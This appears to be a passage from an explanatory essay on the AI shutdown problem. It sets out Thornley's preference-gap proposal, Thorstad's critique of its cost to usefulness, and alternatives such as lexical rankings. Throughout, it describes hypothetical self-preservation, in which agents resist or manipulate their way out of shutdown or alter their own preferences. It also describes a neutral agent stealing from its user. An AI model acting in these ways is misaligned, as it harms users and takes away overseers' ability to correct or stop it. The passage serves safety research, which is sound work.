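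Completing an agent's preferences isn't enough to prevent exploitation, since Elga and Gustafsson's ambiguity-averse agents have complete preferences and can still be exploited. Thornley concedes that the threat of money pumps could lead a neutral agent to modify its preferences. But he argues that this would probably be difficult and use a lot of resources, and that the agent would do it in the way that used the fewest, which people would be likely to notice.

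### What the gaps cost in performance

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to have such gaps in their preferences by giving them a lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents learn to vary the length at random. An online summary of the paper reports that in new settings, these agents were significantly less likely than others to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

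Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent gives up a lot for this safety. In his example, an agent collects coins on a simple grid. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. A standard agent extends the game if it can then collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral only sometimes extends it.

Cullen and colleagues use two measures that don't capture this loss. The first measures neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible game lengths. The second measures usefulness by how many coins the agent collects compared with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. An agent that plays both short and long games perfectly, and chooses between them with equal probability, gets the maximum score on both measures.

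Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game allows two. This agent averages 1.5 coins, while an agent that always extends the game gets two. If the long game allows 100 coins, the averages are 50.5 and 100. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long game can make the loss as large as one likes. With two equally likely lengths, the loss is always less than half of what the agent that extends the game gets, but with more lengths it can be more than half.

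Thorstad blames this loss on training the agent to have no preference between lives of different lengths. In that sense he blames the gaps, since on Thornley's definition an agent with a gap chooses at random. But an agent that was exactly indifferent between long and short games, and chose at random, would lose just as many coins. The loss comes from ignoring the length of the game when the people using the agent care about what it could do with more time. Thorstad's objection doesn't depend on the agent falling for money pumps or declining trades to avoid them.

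Thornley expects a neutral agent to be reckless, rather than to randomise, once people put it to use. In his example, an agent trying to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it avoids an early shutdown, it will make another $100. Early shutdown is 1% likely if it works honestly and 99% likely if it steals. The expected gain is $100 from working and $3 from stealing. But stealing brings in a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals.

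Thorstad compares this way of thinking to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because you'll be better off keeping the money whether or not you are jailed. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which someone demands ten dollars to protect your parked car. He argues that refusing is a mistake because you prefer losing ten dollars to having a smashed windscreen. But a neutral agent doesn't prefer a long and productive life to a short one, so making early shutdown likely is no loss by its own preferences.

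Thornley and Thorstad can both be right, because they measure the loss by different preferences. The agent has given up something it doesn't prefer to what it gets, like the agent that keeps A in the single-souring tree. But its user would much rather have $100 than $3. When someone builds an agent to serve other people, the fact that it satisfies its own preferences doesn't show that the gaps in them are harmless.

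Thornley accepts that recklessness is a disadvantage, but replies that a neutral agent will let people shut it down and retrain it, for example so that it also cares about avoiding theft. If stealing then counts as $0 instead of $2, the agent prefers working to stealing no matter when it is shut down. People can correct particular mistakes this way, but they have to find them first, and the agent still ignores how its actions affect how long it will run.

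### Whether a safe agent needs gaps

Even a large loss might be worth accepting if nothing else would keep an AI from resisting shutdown. Thorstad doubts that Thornley's first theorem shows that nothing else would. He points out that people will usually have a reason for asking an agent to shut down, so the request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful. An agent that cares about what people want may then prefer to comply. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley could answer that his proposal is meant for agents that don't care enough about what people want, in case other training fails.

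Another argument is that an agent with complete preferences can care about how it acts as well as about the state of the world. A trading agent could give the highest utility to doing what a profit-seeking trader would do if that is legal, and to making no trade if it isn't. This agent has complete preferences and can be very good at its job, but it won't break the law to make more money. One could similarly give an agent a strong preference against interfering with its shutdown button.

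Training such a preference is difficult because it is usually easier to check how much profit an agent made than whether each of its actions was acceptable. It may also be hard to tell whether the agent will keep the preference as it becomes more capable. Thornley favours gaps partly because he thinks they are simpler to teach. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent resists shutdown if it manipulates a user into leaving it on, but not if the user leaves it on because they are satisfied with it. Choosing at random between lives of different lengths is much easier to specify.

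Benavoli and colleagues propose addressing the shutdown problem by giving up a different axiom, continuity, which rules out one consideration being infinitely more important than another. Their agent ranks following a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task, and considers task success only when its options follow the instruction equally well. Such a ranking can still be complete. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn from people's choices that shutting down is preferable exactly when someone has asked for it.

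An AI that completed its preferences wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown. But if its designers had relied on gaps in those preferences to make it safe, completing them would remove that safeguard unless the new preferences included another reason to allow shutdown.

The table compares completion with the two ways of keeping gaps. For completion, it uses the agent that gives love a weight of 0.45.

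| | Precautionary rule | Plan-respecting tie-break | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring tree | Keeps A | Ends with A or B | Keeps A |
| Precaution tree | Pays for A− | Ends with A or B | Keeps A |
| What the agent forgoes | B in the single-souring tree, one unit of money in the precaution tree, and sometimes a better total across several trees | An acceptable alternative, and the freedom to settle later gaps afresh | Options that rank higher under another acceptable weighing, and any safety that depended on its gaps |
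| What it must assume about offers | It knows the tree, or at least the chances of later offers | It can plan before the offers arrive, using a good enough model of them | Nothing for separate choices whose goods add up, but it needs foresight when one trade leads to another |
| What it must assume about itself | It might settle a later gap either way | It will remember its plan or refusals and act on them, even when it no longer has a reason to | It can settle on one exchange rate and keep to it, and its preferences satisfy the other axioms |
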